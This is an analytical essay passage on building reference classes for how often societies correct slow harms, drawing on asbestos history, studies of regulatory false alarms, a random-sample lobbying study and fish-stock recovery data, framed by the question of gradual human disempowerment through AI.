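Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* traces the history of one of these hazards, mainly in Britain. In 1898, nineteen years after large-scale mining began in Canada, the factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A medical inspector had put the dust under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like particles. Two more women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910, but policymakers ignored all of these reports when they received them.

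In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The patient said that everyone else from his original workroom had died, mostly at around 30, but nobody checked this. Murray added that factories now took more trouble to control dust, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. That year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

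The British government finally commissioned a health survey of asbestos workers, which appeared in 1930. A quarter of the 363 workers examined had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and so did two-thirds of those employed for 20 years or more. The true figures were probably higher, because the survey missed workers who had already left because of illness. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations a year later, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought only two prosecutions before 1969.

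Evidence that asbestos caused cancer followed. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that is usually fatal within a year. Some victims had been exposed only by playing on waste dumps as children. Britain's 1969 regulations still took no account of cancer. Controls tightened during the 1980s after pressure from television documentaries, unions and victims' families. France banned asbestos in 1997, and Britain's ban took effect in 1999. The European Union adopted a ban the same year and gave member states until 2005 to apply it.

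Part of the delay came from the 10 to 40 years that asbestos takes to make people ill. Each generation of patients had breathed the dust of an earlier and dirtier factory, so company doctors could reply that conditions had improved, as Murray had in 1906, and nobody could prove them wrong for another few decades. Survivorship bias also added to the delay. In the 1980s workers still pointed to the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party, although Deane had warned against this reasoning in 1898.

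The history is well documented, but the response time depends on which warning one counts as the start and which response as the end.

| Warning that starts the clock | Years to the 1931 regulations | Years to the 1999 British ban |
|---|---|---|
| Deane's report, 1898 | 33 | 101 |
| French report of 50 deaths, 1906 | 25 | 93 |
| Survey of workers, 1930 | 1 | 69 |

The 1931 rules hardly count as a correction, since they went largely unenforced. The bans may date the correction too late, because asbestos imports into the European Union had already fallen from more than 800,000 tonnes a year in 1980 to 100,000 in 1993. Measured by deaths, no correction had happened when Gee and Greenberg wrote, because asbestos cancers were killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain and the number was rising. Companies elsewhere, mostly in developing countries, went on using asbestos.

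A correction can also come too late to prevent most of the harm. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030.

### Why the collection cannot give a correction rate

The agency compiled these histories to draw lessons for policy, and they serve that purpose well. They cannot show what share of slow harms societies corrected, because the editors chose hazards that they knew to be real and that governments had mostly handled badly.

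This leaves out hazards that governments dealt with early. The agency's introduction lists a few from the United States, which banned ozone-damaging gases from aerosol cans in 1977, three years after the first clear warning. In the early 1970s, it also banned the meat of sheep and goats infected with scrapie, a brain disease, from the food chain, which may have helped it avoid mad cow disease. The ozone layer and mad cow disease are also among the 14 case studies, so, as with smoking, the result depends on whether a researcher counts countries separately.

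The omission makes societies look slow. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the first volume's closing review, reports that in many of the cases effective action came many years or decades after the problem was identified, and in some it took over a century. The editors selected these hazards largely because the response was late.

The selection may also make correction look more likely than it was. A hazard becomes well known only after scientists have established the damage, which gives governments better grounds to act. Harms that nobody has recognised cannot appear in the collection. Both optimists and pessimists could therefore cite asbestos, which Europe eventually banned, but only after a century.

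Unfounded warnings are also missing, which distorts the picture of what people could have known. In 1898 Deane singled out four dusty trades, including asbestos work, and a researcher working forward from that year would have to follow all four. The case studies instead start from a known disaster and work back to the earliest person who had foreseen it, and such a search will usually find someone.

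### The 88 alleged false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for the missing false alarms by searching the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless alarm or regulation, most of them from four publications.

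A case qualified as a false positive if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. The researchers took that phrase from a scale used in climate science, where it means at least 67% confidence. They relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, and otherwise on journal articles. Hansen and Tickner published the full list in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the agency's second volume. The list divides as follows.

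| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk traded for another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

A definition of risk was too narrow if critics dismissed one danger and overlooked another, such as nuclear waste. Nitrites can form carcinogens in the body, but they also prevent botulism, so banning them would have reduced the risk of cancer and increased the risk of botulism.

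Only four cases qualified. The United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, through a mechanism that later proved irrelevant to people. In 1976 it set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In 1971 its agriculture department had farmers plant extra corn in case a leaf blight again destroyed much of the harvest, but it did not. American regulators were slow to approve irradiated food, which later reviews found safe for consumers.

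Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the two groups weren't drawn from the same set of warnings. Editors commissioned accounts of the false negatives, while the alleged false positives came from a search for cases that other people had complained about. Hansen and Tickner also argue that regulators are generally reluctant to act on uncertain evidence. If so, false positives may be rare partly because regulation is rare, and we could infer little from their rarity about how often warnings are wrong.

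The count of four false positives also depends heavily on the definition. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but the scare doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of over-regulation, but a study of slow harms would count MMR as a false positive alongside saccharin, since in both cases the feared harm did not exist. The 32 unresolved cases make the count even less certain. If regulators had acted in all of them and later research found no danger in any, the number of false positives would rise from 4 to 36, or from 5% of the list to 41%.

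### Cox's objection

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praised the idea of checking the record but objected to how Hansen and colleagues had done it. Cox argued that they had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real although nobody had demonstrated actual or potential harm. For instance, they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as known causes. They had also taken the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risk from dioxin was real. Such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real, which might explain why they found so few false positives.

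Hansen and colleagues responded in the same journal, and Hansen and Tickner returned to the issue in 2013. They accept that sorting the cases is partly subjective and that other researchers might get a slightly different count. They reply that they have stated their criteria and listed every case so that anyone can repeat the exercise, and that they feel confident in the main finding because there are so many cases.

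The openness is a merit, but the number of cases does not answer Cox's objection. A rule that leans towards calling risks real will do so whether it is applied to eight cases or 88. Still, the objection casts more doubt on the 28 risks classed as real than on the four false positives. A risk that Hansen and colleagues wrongly called real would not automatically become a false positive, because that category requires positive evidence of safety. Many such cases would move to "the jury is still out", already the largest group.

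Two books had dismissed acid rain as little or no threat to American forests, lakes or health. In 1996 a federal research programme reported that most forests showed no known damage, but that some sensitive ones did, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the east. Hansen and Tickner reasonably call this a real risk, but a reference class of slow harms would also need a rule for how much damage a harm must do to be included.

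### Setting the standard for a credible warning

A reference class built from warnings must state how credible a warning has to be for inclusion. *Twelve late lessons* offers a usable scale of proof, from "scientifically based suspicion" through "reasonable grounds for concern" and the "balance of evidence" to proof "beyond reasonable doubt". A higher standard admits fewer false alarms, but it also makes societies look faster because their response time is measured from a later date, as the asbestos table shows.

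A class that admits only hazards with strong early evidence will also favour harms that were already on their way to correction, and omit those that nobody in power chose to investigate. The strongest early evidence on asbestos, for example, came from the 1930 survey, which the government had commissioned. By the time officials pay for research of that quality, they have already begun to respond. "Reasonable grounds for concern" seems a better threshold, provided the researcher deals with the false alarms it lets in.

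The assessment must also use only the evidence available at the time. In 1933 a British medical inspector looked back at findings from 1910 and 1911, including an experiment on rats, and judged that they had given reasonable grounds for suspecting asbestos dust. Yet official inquiries soon after those findings, the last in 1917, had found too little evidence to justify further action. The inspector knew the results of the 1930 survey, which came after those inquiries. To reduce hindsight, a researcher could give assessors only documents written before a fixed date, with the name of the substance removed.

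Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* comes closer to such a class than the agency does, because it includes warnings that proved wrong as well as ones that proved right. Mazur took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that the researcher Edward Lawless had already identified, and judged a generation later which warnings had been right. Mazur then looked for early features that separated the true warnings from the false ones, such as who first raised the alarm and what biases its main supporters had. However, the list contains only alarms that became public controversies, and knowing that a warning was true does not show whether anyone corrected the harm.

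A false alarm is easy to confuse with a successful correction, because in both cases people raise an alarm, a government may act, and no disaster follows. Schubert counted the year 2000 computer problem as a disaster that people had worked to avert, while the agency's 2001 introduction mentions it as a possible false positive. To decide which it was, a researcher needs evidence of what happened where nobody made the repairs.

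Suppose a researcher collects 100 credible warnings. In 30 cases society corrected a real harm, in 40 it left a real harm uncorrected, in 20 there was no real harm, and 10 remain unresolved. The correction rate among the settled real harms is 30 out of 70, or 43%. If the researcher counts the 20 false alarms as corrections because nothing bad happened, the rate rises to 50 out of 90, or 56%. If the 10 unresolved cases all turn out to be real harms, the correction rate among real harms could be anywhere from 38% to 50%, depending on how many of the 10 society corrects.

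The 43% applies only to real harms that someone has credibly warned about. This suits the argument from past corrections, which is about whether people would reverse AI's erosion of human influence if it happened. Whether Kulveit and colleagues are right to expect that erosion is a separate question, and a forecaster who mixed the two could mistake doubt that it will happen for confidence that people would reverse it.

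## Policy disputes drawn at random from lobbying records

Researchers can keep outcomes from influencing which cases they choose by drawing the cases at random before anyone knows how they will end. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues did this in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), drawing 98 disputes over US federal policy and following each for up to four years. They wanted to know who wins in Washington, and thought earlier studies had relied too much on vivid examples and on issues that had already come to a vote.

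### How the researchers drew the issues

Nobody keeps a list of all the policy issues in Washington, so the researchers started with the organisations that lobby on them. Under a 1995 law, organisations that spent more than a minimum amount on lobbying had to report to Congress every six months at that time and name the issues they had worked on. In the 1996 records, 5,907 organisations had filed 19,692 reports, which mentioned issues 49,518 times. The researchers then took four steps:

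1. They drew organisations at random, in proportion to the number of issues each had mentioned. An organisation with 56 mentions had 56 times the chance of one with a single mention.
2. They interviewed someone on the staff of each organisation, usually its head of government relations, and asked about the most recent federal issue that person had worked on. Many people wanted to discuss a more interesting issue, but the interviewers held them to the most recent one.
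3. They asked who else was involved, and tried to interview a leading member of each side.
4. They searched public records and telephoned again about 18 months later. They recorded the outcome at the end of the two-year Congress in which they had found the issue, and again at the end of the next Congress.

A side consisted of everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. When the government proposed to limit sulphur in petrol, for example, environmental groups and car makers were on one side and oil refiners were on the other. The 98 issues had 214 sides and 2,221 important participants, about 40% of whom were government officials. Of the 214 sides, 130 wanted a change and 84 defended existing policy (Baumgartner 2008, *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington*).

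When a lobbyist named an issue, neither the lobbyist nor the interviewer knew how it would end, whereas the European Environment Agency's editors chose hazards whose histories they already knew. The random draw also included disputes that few historians would have recorded, such as one over the trade in bear organs. Twelve of the 98 issues received no newspaper coverage.

The sample was not perfectly random. Of the 173 people the researchers approached, 75 declined, some because they preferred not to discuss a pending issue. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2000) also reported in *Advocacy and Policy Argumentation* that the first 14 issues came from a pilot study limited to organisations that lobbied on health. This probably biased the final sample only slightly, since health accounted for 21% of it and 18% of all lobbying reports in 2000.

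### What happened to the 98 issues

| Outcome | End of first Congress | End of next Congress |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 (69%) | 58 (59%) |
| Modest change | 13 (13%) | 13 (13%) |
| Significant change | 17 (17%) | 27 (28%) |

A change counted as significant if it was likely to have a large effect on the people concerned. Supporters of a significant change usually got most or all of what they wanted, while supporters of a modest change got only part. In one modest change, campaigners who wanted health insurance to cover newborn hearing tests obtained 22 state grants of about $150,000 each.

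Policy usually stayed the same, but about two-thirds of the changes were significant. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute both patterns to limited attention. Congress can take up only a few of the problems people bring to it, so most proposals stall. Politicians rarely reopen a policy unless they think something is seriously wrong with it, and then they are willing to change a lot.

A side's resources were only weakly correlated with its success (0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and the side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time. The president's position mattered more. Significant change followed within four years on 8 of the 12 issues where the administration pushed for a change, but on only 3 of the 18 where it defended existing policy.

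Baumgartner explains the weak effect of money with a simple model. Suppose that policy reflects the balance of power plus some random influences, E:

policy = power + E

Then, over any period,

change in policy = change in power + E

If the balance of power hardly moves in four years, changes in policy will look random, even though powerful groups shaped the existing policy. This makes the finding less reassuring than it seems. An industry that profits from a harm only needs policy to stay the same, as it did on most of these issues. In gradual disempowerment, the balance of power itself would shift over decades, and the model predicts that policy would shift with it, so the model gives no reason to expect wealth to be harmless in that case.

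### Why a policy change is not a correction

By the end of the study, policy had changed on 41% of the issues. This is not a base rate of correction, because many of the disputes were not about a harm that both sides recognised. One of the significant changes was the repeal of the estate tax, and the two sides disagreed about whether that corrected an injustice or created one. Other disputes were about buying military aircraft. Sometimes it may have been better for policy to stay the same. For instance, if older pilots are less safe, the public benefited whenever Congress declined to raise the retirement age for pilots.

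Two of the changes do look like corrections. Congress ordered new rules to protect hospital workers from needle injuries, with no votes against, and nobody tried to repeal the law. The Environmental Protection Agency cut the sulphur allowed in petrol by 90%, and the next administration extended the policy to diesel. A researcher would still need to check whether injuries and pollution fell.

Nuclear waste shows why that check matters. Spent fuel had been building up at American power stations for decades, and in 1982 Congress promised a national storage site for it by 1998. In 2002 the Bush administration approved Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site. The study counted this as a significant change, but six years later it had not reduced the harm. The fuel was still at the power stations, and Harry Reid of Nevada, by then the Senate majority leader, had said that the site would never open.

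A harm can also grow while policy stays the same, and a study of policy change would not record it. For example, a law might protect workers' influence by giving them a vote on their firm's decisions, but software could take over those decisions without any change to the law.

To turn the sample into a reference class, a researcher would first have to pick out the slow harms without looking at their outcomes. Few of the 98 issues would qualify. If ten did and society had corrected four of them, the 95% confidence interval for the correction rate would run from 12% to 74%. The researcher would need a much larger sample.

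### Four years in the life of a slow harm

Britain banned asbestos 101 years after Lucy Deane's first report on it. A four-year study that began at a random moment in that period would have had about a 4% chance of including the ban.

The lobbying study doesn't show what share of its issues would eventually change. The 58 unchanged issues are censored cases, and at least six more issues, including bankruptcy law, changed significantly after the study period. Four years of data are also too little to show how the trend would continue. Of the issues still unchanged at the start of each Congress, 31% changed in the first and 15% in the second. If 15% of the remaining issues changed in every later Congress, 88% of the original 98 would have changed after another 20 years. If that share kept halving with each Congress instead, the total would level off at about 49%.

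The rate may have fallen because lobbyists tend to work on whatever is close to a decision. Asking about the most recent issue would then catch many disputes just before they were settled, and make change look faster than it usually is.

A snapshot also has the opposite bias, because it catches long disputes more often than short ones. Suppose that each year one dispute begins that will last a year and another begins that will last ten. On any given day, ten long disputes and one short one will be under way, although equal numbers began. Of the 98 issues, 67 had already been the subject of lobbying before the Congress in which the researchers found them. To measure how long corrections take, a researcher should sample harms by the year someone first raised them, rather than from those still in dispute on a particular day.

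### Issues that nobody lobbied on

An issue could enter the sample only if an organisation was paying someone to work on it. Baumgartner and colleagues looked for missing issues by comparing their sample with a Gallup poll that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Crime and family policy accounted for 26% of the public's answers but 5% of the lobbying issues. For the economy and taxation, the figures were 19% and 2%. The sample contained nothing on raising the minimum wage or expanding unemployment benefits. Poor people have little money to spend on lobbyists, and the liberal campaign groups that might have spoken for them were mostly working on the environment and consumer protection.

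The records are also incomplete because, in 1996, organisations that spent less than $20,500 on lobbying in six months did not have to register, and the law did not cover lawsuits, advertising or grassroots campaigns. According to a review of the book for the Cato Institute, the sample also centres on Congress, whereas powerful groups may have more influence inside government agencies, where they may face no organised opposition.

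Lobbyists also avoid lost causes. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that an issue with no chance of success would not have entered their sample, because nobody would have been working on it. They also expect change to be more common in their sample than among public policies in general. The draw therefore did not select on actual outcomes, which nobody knew yet, but it did depend on the outcomes lobbyists expected.

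For slow harms, these omissions probably make correction look more common than it is. Suppose half of all harms have organised opponents, and societies correct 40% of those harms but only 5% of the rest. The true correction rate would be 22.5%, but a sample from lobbying records would show 40%.

### Issues that drew a crowd

Among the issues that did have lobbyists, the method favoured those that had many. Suppose an organisation works on n issues. Its chance of selection is proportional to n, and the person interviewed then names any one of those issues with probability 1/n. Multiplying the two cancels n, so each organisation working on an issue adds the same amount to that issue's chance of selection. If k organisations work on it,

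chance of selection ∝ k × n × (1/n) = k

The sample gives more weight to issues that concern more organisations, so an issue that concerns 300 organisations is 300 times as likely to enter it as an issue that concerns one. Baumgartner and colleagues explain this weighting correctly, but in one passage they call the sample unweighted.

The weighting could matter a great deal because lobbying is concentrated on a few issues. Baumgartner and Leech (2001), in *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons*, randomly sampled 200 mentions of issues from the 1996 reports and removed duplicates, which left 137 issues. The top seven issues (5%) accounted for more than 45% of the lobbying, and the bottom half for less than 3%. The median issue involved 15 organisations, while the largest, a huge government spending bill, involved 1,788. Small issues are probably even more common than these figures suggest,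 because an issue with more mentions was more likely to be selected here too.

With lobbying this uneven, the rate of policy change depends heavily on whether issues count equally or are weighted by the lobbying they attracted. If policy changed on all seven of the top issues and on 26 of the other 130, the rate per issue would be 33 out of 137, or 24%. In the weighted rate, the top seven would contribute 45 percentage points, their share of all the lobbying. If the 26 smaller issues attracted a typical amount of lobbying for their group, they would add a fifth of the remaining 55 points, or 11. The weighted rate would be 56%, more than twice as high.

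A researcher who knows the number of organisations, k, that worked on each issue can recover the rate per issue by weighting each case by 1/k. The published results of the 98-issue study allow a rough version of this correction. Baumgartner and colleagues graded issues by salience, using counts of bills, hearings and news stories. Policy changed on 21 of the 64 issues with low or moderate salience (33%) and on 19 of the 34 with high or very high salience (56%). The researchers' test found no statistically significant relationship between salience and outcome, so the gap may be partly chance. If the more salient issues were ten times more likely to enter the sample, each would count as a tenth of a case, and the overall rate would fall from 41% to 34%. A larger correction for salience could not push it below 33%, the rate for the less salient group. Issues missing from the sample are a more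 serious problem, because the sample contains no information about how often policy changes on them.

Which rate is more relevant to AI depends on how disempowerment happens. A national bill on AI and employment would attract hundreds of organisations, so the record of heavily lobbied issues would be the better guide. But people could also lose influence through thousands of small decisions to let software assess benefit claims or draft regulations, each of interest mainly to the company selling the software. Baumgartner and Leech found that public-interest groups were nearly absent from such small issues. On the 32 issues that attracted only one or two organisations, unions accounted for one of the 41 instances of lobbying, and citizen groups and other nonprofits together accounted for one more.

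### A register for losses of influence

A comparable register for slow losses of influence would have to record complaints when people first made them, and go back far enough for researchers to follow each one for decades. American lobbying records do not go back far enough. An earlier law dates from 1946, but most organisations avoided registering under it.

Old petitions to legislatures might work better. A researcher could draw petitions at random from the first half of the twentieth century and keep those in which a group complained of losing its say over decisions that affected it. Assessors would see only the petition, and other researchers would then trace what happened over the next 50 years. Nobody would have to wait for the outcomes, and the outcomes still could not influence which cases were chosen.

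Petitions cost less than lobbyists, but they also require people to organise. A second register, such as court cases, would help to estimate how many losses of influence went unrecorded. Suppose the petitions contain 60 losses, the court records contain 50, and 20 appear in both. The court records therefore include a third of the losses in the petitions. If they include a third of all losses, there were 150 in total. The two registers together list 90, so 60 are missing. This assumes that a group that petitions is no more likely than others to go to court. In practice, well-organised groups would do both, so the true number of missing losses would be higher.

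People who lose influence through gradual disempowerment may also lose the means to get their complaints on record. In the lobbying study, unions already lost to business on nine of the eleven issues where the two were opposed. If AI weakened workers' bargaining power, unions would have less money for lobbyists. Fewer of workers' later losses would then appear in the lobbying register, and the fall in complaints could be mistaken for an improvement.

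Researchers could avoid relying on complaints by choosing towns, firms and government agencies at random and checking every few years who can block decisions there. This would detect losses of influence that nobody had protested, but it would require an agreed measure of influence and observations from before the losses began.

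## Fish stocks and the harms that nobody measures

Fisheries scientists already track a slow harm across thousands of separate cases. They divide sea fish into stocks, each usually a population of one species in one area, and estimate how much of each stock is left. The harm is overfishing, which means boats take fish faster than breeding replaces them. Because its outcome is a quantity of fish, it leaves less room for argument than smoking or slavery did.

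The usual benchmark is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can supply year after year. A very small stock produces few young, and in a very large one the fish compete for food, so the sustainable catch is largest in between. Scientists write B for the weight of fish in a stock, its biomass, and U for the share of it that boats catch each year. They compare B and U with the levels that would give the maximum sustainable yield. This makes a correction easy to define. A stock has fallen below its target biomass, people cut the catch, and the stock climbs back above the target and stays there.

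### The stocks that scientists measure

*Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn and colleagues, 2020) gathered trends for the stocks that scientists formally assess, which supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached the proposed targets. Regions with less-developed management had three times the harvest rates and half the abundance. The available evidence suggested that unassessed stocks were little managed and in poor shape. Ray Hilborn, who led the study, called the story of worldwide decline and failing management "totally wrong" (Columbia Basin Bulletin, *UW Study Says Effective Fisheries Management Is Working*).

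Taken alone, the measured half would make too encouraging a reference class, because the reasons people measure a stock also affect how well it does. In Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026), Manuel Barange, head of fisheries at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), explains that tuna is lucrative, so it attracts money for both assessment and management. For a low-value fish such as Senegalese sardinella, setting up management would be "financially crippling". Measurement also helps management directly, because it is hard for officials to set a sensible catch limit without knowing roughly how many fish there are. The capacity to measure a stock therefore tends to come with the capacity to manage it, and the stocks with good data are the ones that people were most likely to correct.

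Rich countries have gaps in their data too. Neubauer, Thorson and colleagues (2018), in *Drivers and rates of stock assessments in the United States*, studied 569 American stocks. Most of the fish landed in every region came from assessed stocks, but scientists had assessed fewer than half of the species landed.

The FAO's figures cover more of the world and look worse. Its 2026 report, according to Mongabay, draws on 2,665 stocks, an estimated 70% of the global total, and classes 37.6% of them as overfished. The other 62.4% are sustainable and supply 72.6% of the catch by weight, because larger and more productive stocks tend to be better managed. *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026* (Wyke, 2026) adds that about 91% of assessed tuna stocks are sustainable, as are all 15 monitored stocks in the Antarctic, compared with 58 of 127 in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. Neighbouring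 stocks often share managers, so the Antarctic figure may represent one success rather than 15.

The sustainable share was 64.5% two years earlier. Wyke attributes part of the fall to new methods and added stocks. Earlier reports covered about 500 stocks, and most of the increase in that number came from splitting existing stocks. For example, the FAO used to count Mediterranean hake as one stock and now counts 12. Adams's readers disagreed over the same choice when deciding whether smoking was one case or many.

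None of these percentages is a base rate of correction, because a stock that was never overfished counts as sustainable even though there was nothing to correct. Calculating the base rate requires a list of stocks that were once depleted and a record of what happened to each.

### Bounds on the overall rate

Suppose that researchers have good data on half of all depleted stocks, and that 70% of those recovered. These measured recoveries make up 35% of all depleted stocks. The overall recovery rate could then be anywhere from 35%, if none of the unmeasured stocks recovered, to 85%, if all of them did.

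More generally, let c be the share of cases that researchers have observed and r the recovery rate among them. Then

cr ≤ overall rate ≤ cr + (1 − c)

The gap between the limits is 1 − c, the share of cases with no data. It stays the same whether the observed half contains 50 stocks or 5,000. Unlike the earlier formula for a biased list, this calculation doesn't require a guess about how much more likely corrected harms are to be recorded than uncorrected ones.

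The limits also depend on what counts as a case. Assessed stocks supply about half of the catch, but unassessed stocks are mostly smaller and more numerous. If assessed stocks made up only a fifth of all stocks and 70% of them recovered, the overall recovery rate could be anywhere from 14% to 94%.

Researchers can narrow the range with an assumption or with new data. They might assume that unmeasured stocks recover no more often than measured ones, which lowers the upper limit to 70%. *Status and Solutions for the World's Unassessed Fisheries* (Costello, Ovando and colleagues, 2012) offers some support for this assumption. The paper estimated the condition of thousands of unassessed fisheries from catch records and the biology of each species. The small ones were in substantially worse condition than assessed fisheries, while the large ones might be doing nearly as well. The assumption is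 therefore reasonable for fish, but these results don't support the stronger claim that every unmeasured stock is failing.

New data help more. Suppose the researchers draw 40 unmeasured stocks at random, investigate them closely and find that eight recovered. Their best estimate of the recovery rate in the unmeasured half is then 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 35%.

| What researchers know about the unmeasured half | Overall recovery rate |
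|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% to 85% |
| It recovers no more often than the measured half | 35% to 70% |
| 8 of 40 stocks drawn at random recovered | About 40% to 52% |

Forty difficult cases drawn from the missing half would teach the researchers more about the overall rate than thousands of further measurements of tuna.

### Whether the measured stocks recovered, and why

Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021), in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, challenged Hilborn's result even for the measured stocks. Because stocks vary so much, their average can exceed the target while some are depleted. For example, if one stock is at 1.7 times its target and another at half its target, the average is 1.1. Britten and colleagues combined five ways of averaging with two definitions of the target biomass. Six of the ten combinations indicated that stocks had recovered on average, and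 four did not. In all ten, the margin of error for biomass included values on both sides of the target. The right weighting depends on the purpose, since weighting stocks by size suits someone concerned about the food supply, while equal weights suit someone concerned about the variety of species.

On the less favourable figures, the share of stocks below target fell from a peak of 57% in 2007 to 48% in 2016. This net change doesn't show how many stocks recovered. If there were 100 stocks, 57 would have been below target at the start and 48 at the end. If nine recovered and no healthy stocks fell below target, the recovery rate was 9 out of 57, or 16%. If 20 recovered and 11 healthy stocks fell below target, it was 35%. Researchers need to track each depleted stock separately to know which of these happened.

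How much credit management deserves is also in dispute. Hilborn and colleagues see it as the main reason for the recoveries, and the contrast between regions fits that view. But those regions also differ in wealth, the species they catch and how fast their waters are warming, so the contrast alone cannot isolate management's effect.

Fish can also become more or less productive for reasons outside a manager's control. *Abrupt declines in fish productivity often precede stock collapses in marine fisheries* (Pélissié, Devictor and colleagues, 2026) examined how much 315 stocks would have grown without fishing. It found a sudden, lasting shift in 81 of them, downwards in 42 and upwards in 39. Downward shifts were more common where the sea had warmed faster, and fishing intensity did not help explain them. But temperature and the other factors studied left most of the variation unexplained, so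 this is weak evidence that fishing is harmless.

Such shifts make recovery harder even when managers act. Britten, Dowd and colleagues (2017), in *Extended fisheries recovery timelines in a changing environment*, modelled 276 stocks and compared forecasts that allowed productivity to change with forecasts that held it constant. Changing productivity lowered the chance of recovery by 19% on average with no fishing, and by 42% if fishing continued at 90% of the maximum sustainable rate.

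Other evidence suggests that fishing affects whether stocks recover. *Demographics and recovery potential of exploited marine teleosts* reports that 88% of 77 commercial stocks had a moderate or high capacity to recover if fishing stopped, yet the stocks shrank in 57% of the years studied. North Sea herring also recovered quickly from a collapse once boats caught less of it, although Pélissié and colleagues found no other abrupt recovery of this kind. Reducing catches probably helps most depleted stocks, but it remains unsettled how much of the average improvement this explains.

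A researcher building a reference class should record a society's response and the result separately. Growth in a fish stock caused by changes in the water doesn't count as a correction, and neither does a fishing ban that fails, but the ban does show that a society noticed the harm and acted.

### Recoveries that later estimates erased

Scientists can't count the fish in a stock directly, so they estimate its biomass with models that combine catches, surveys and assumptions about growth and death. Whenever they reassess a stock, they revise their estimates for all past years. Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, used these revisions to check the models. For 230 stocks, they compared each older assessment's estimate of biomass at the time with the latest assessment's estimate for the same year.

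The older assessments had overstated biomass, relative to its historical maximum, by 11.5% on average. The error was much larger for collapsed stocks, whose estimates had halved after 14 years of hindsight, while those for healthy stocks had risen by about a fifth. If current assessments contain similar errors, 24 of the 230 stocks have fallen below a tenth of their maximum, instead of the 13 that scientists recognise.

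Errors of this kind can produce what Edgar and colleagues call phantom recoveries. For example, a stock might stay constant at 30% of its maximum. An assessment in 2015 gets the earlier years right but puts 2015 at 36%, so the stock seems to be recovering. In 2020 scientists revise the 2015 figure to 30% and put 2020 at 36%, so managers hear for a second time that the stock is growing when it has not grown.

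Froese and Pauly (2024), in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, endorsed the criticism and concluded that current models overestimate how productive stocks are and how well they recover. But Hilborn replied, in a news report carried by the fishing industry site Saving Seafood (2024), that much of what Edgar and colleagues recommend is "already in place" and that many managers already look back at historical trends. That reply is more about the remedies than the size of the error, and Edgar and colleagues found no sign that the error had shrunk in recent assessments.

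Their test has a weakness because it treats the latest assessment, which is also a model, as the closest to the truth. They also report that the average rise in biomass since 2006 came from sustainable stocks, while overfished stocks stayed low. But they sorted the stocks by their condition at the end of the record, so a depleted stock that had recovered would appear in the sustainable group. The comparison therefore does not show that depleted stocks fail to recover.

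Edgar and colleagues point out that these 230 stocks are better documented and managed than most. If even their recoveries are sometimes illusory, the lower limit in the earlier calculation is too high. For example, if a tenth of the recorded recoveries never happened, the rate in the measured half falls from 70% to 63%, and the lower limit for all stocks falls from 35% to about 32%. A researcher can reduce this error by counting a recovery only after a later assessment confirms it.

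### Shifting baselines

Accurate figures can still mislead if people compare them with the wrong starting point. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of scientists takes the fish stocks it finds at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with fewer fish and treats that lower level as normal. Over several careers the losses become very large, but each generation sees only part of them.

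Pauly thought scientists should make more use of old anecdotes. One came from a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that tangled his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, the sea between Denmark and Sweden. The tuna had no market then, so catch statistics would not have recorded them.

A shifting baseline can make a continuing loss look like a correction. Suppose a stock weighed 1,000 tonnes in 1900, 200 tonnes in 1990 and 300 tonnes in 2020. Measured from 1990, it has grown by 50%, but it is still 70% below its 1900 weight.

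This affects the dispute over recovery. Britten, Duarte and Worm used two targets, one from the stock assessments and the other set at half the largest biomass on record. The assessment targets were lower on average, so they allow more depletion before a stock counts as unhealthy. Even the stricter target depends on when records began. The biomass series that Edgar and colleagues used covered 47 years on average, and people had fished many of these waters for centuries. For 38 stocks, Edgar and colleagues compared the largest recorded biomass with estimates of the unfished level and found close agreement, but those estimates also came from models.

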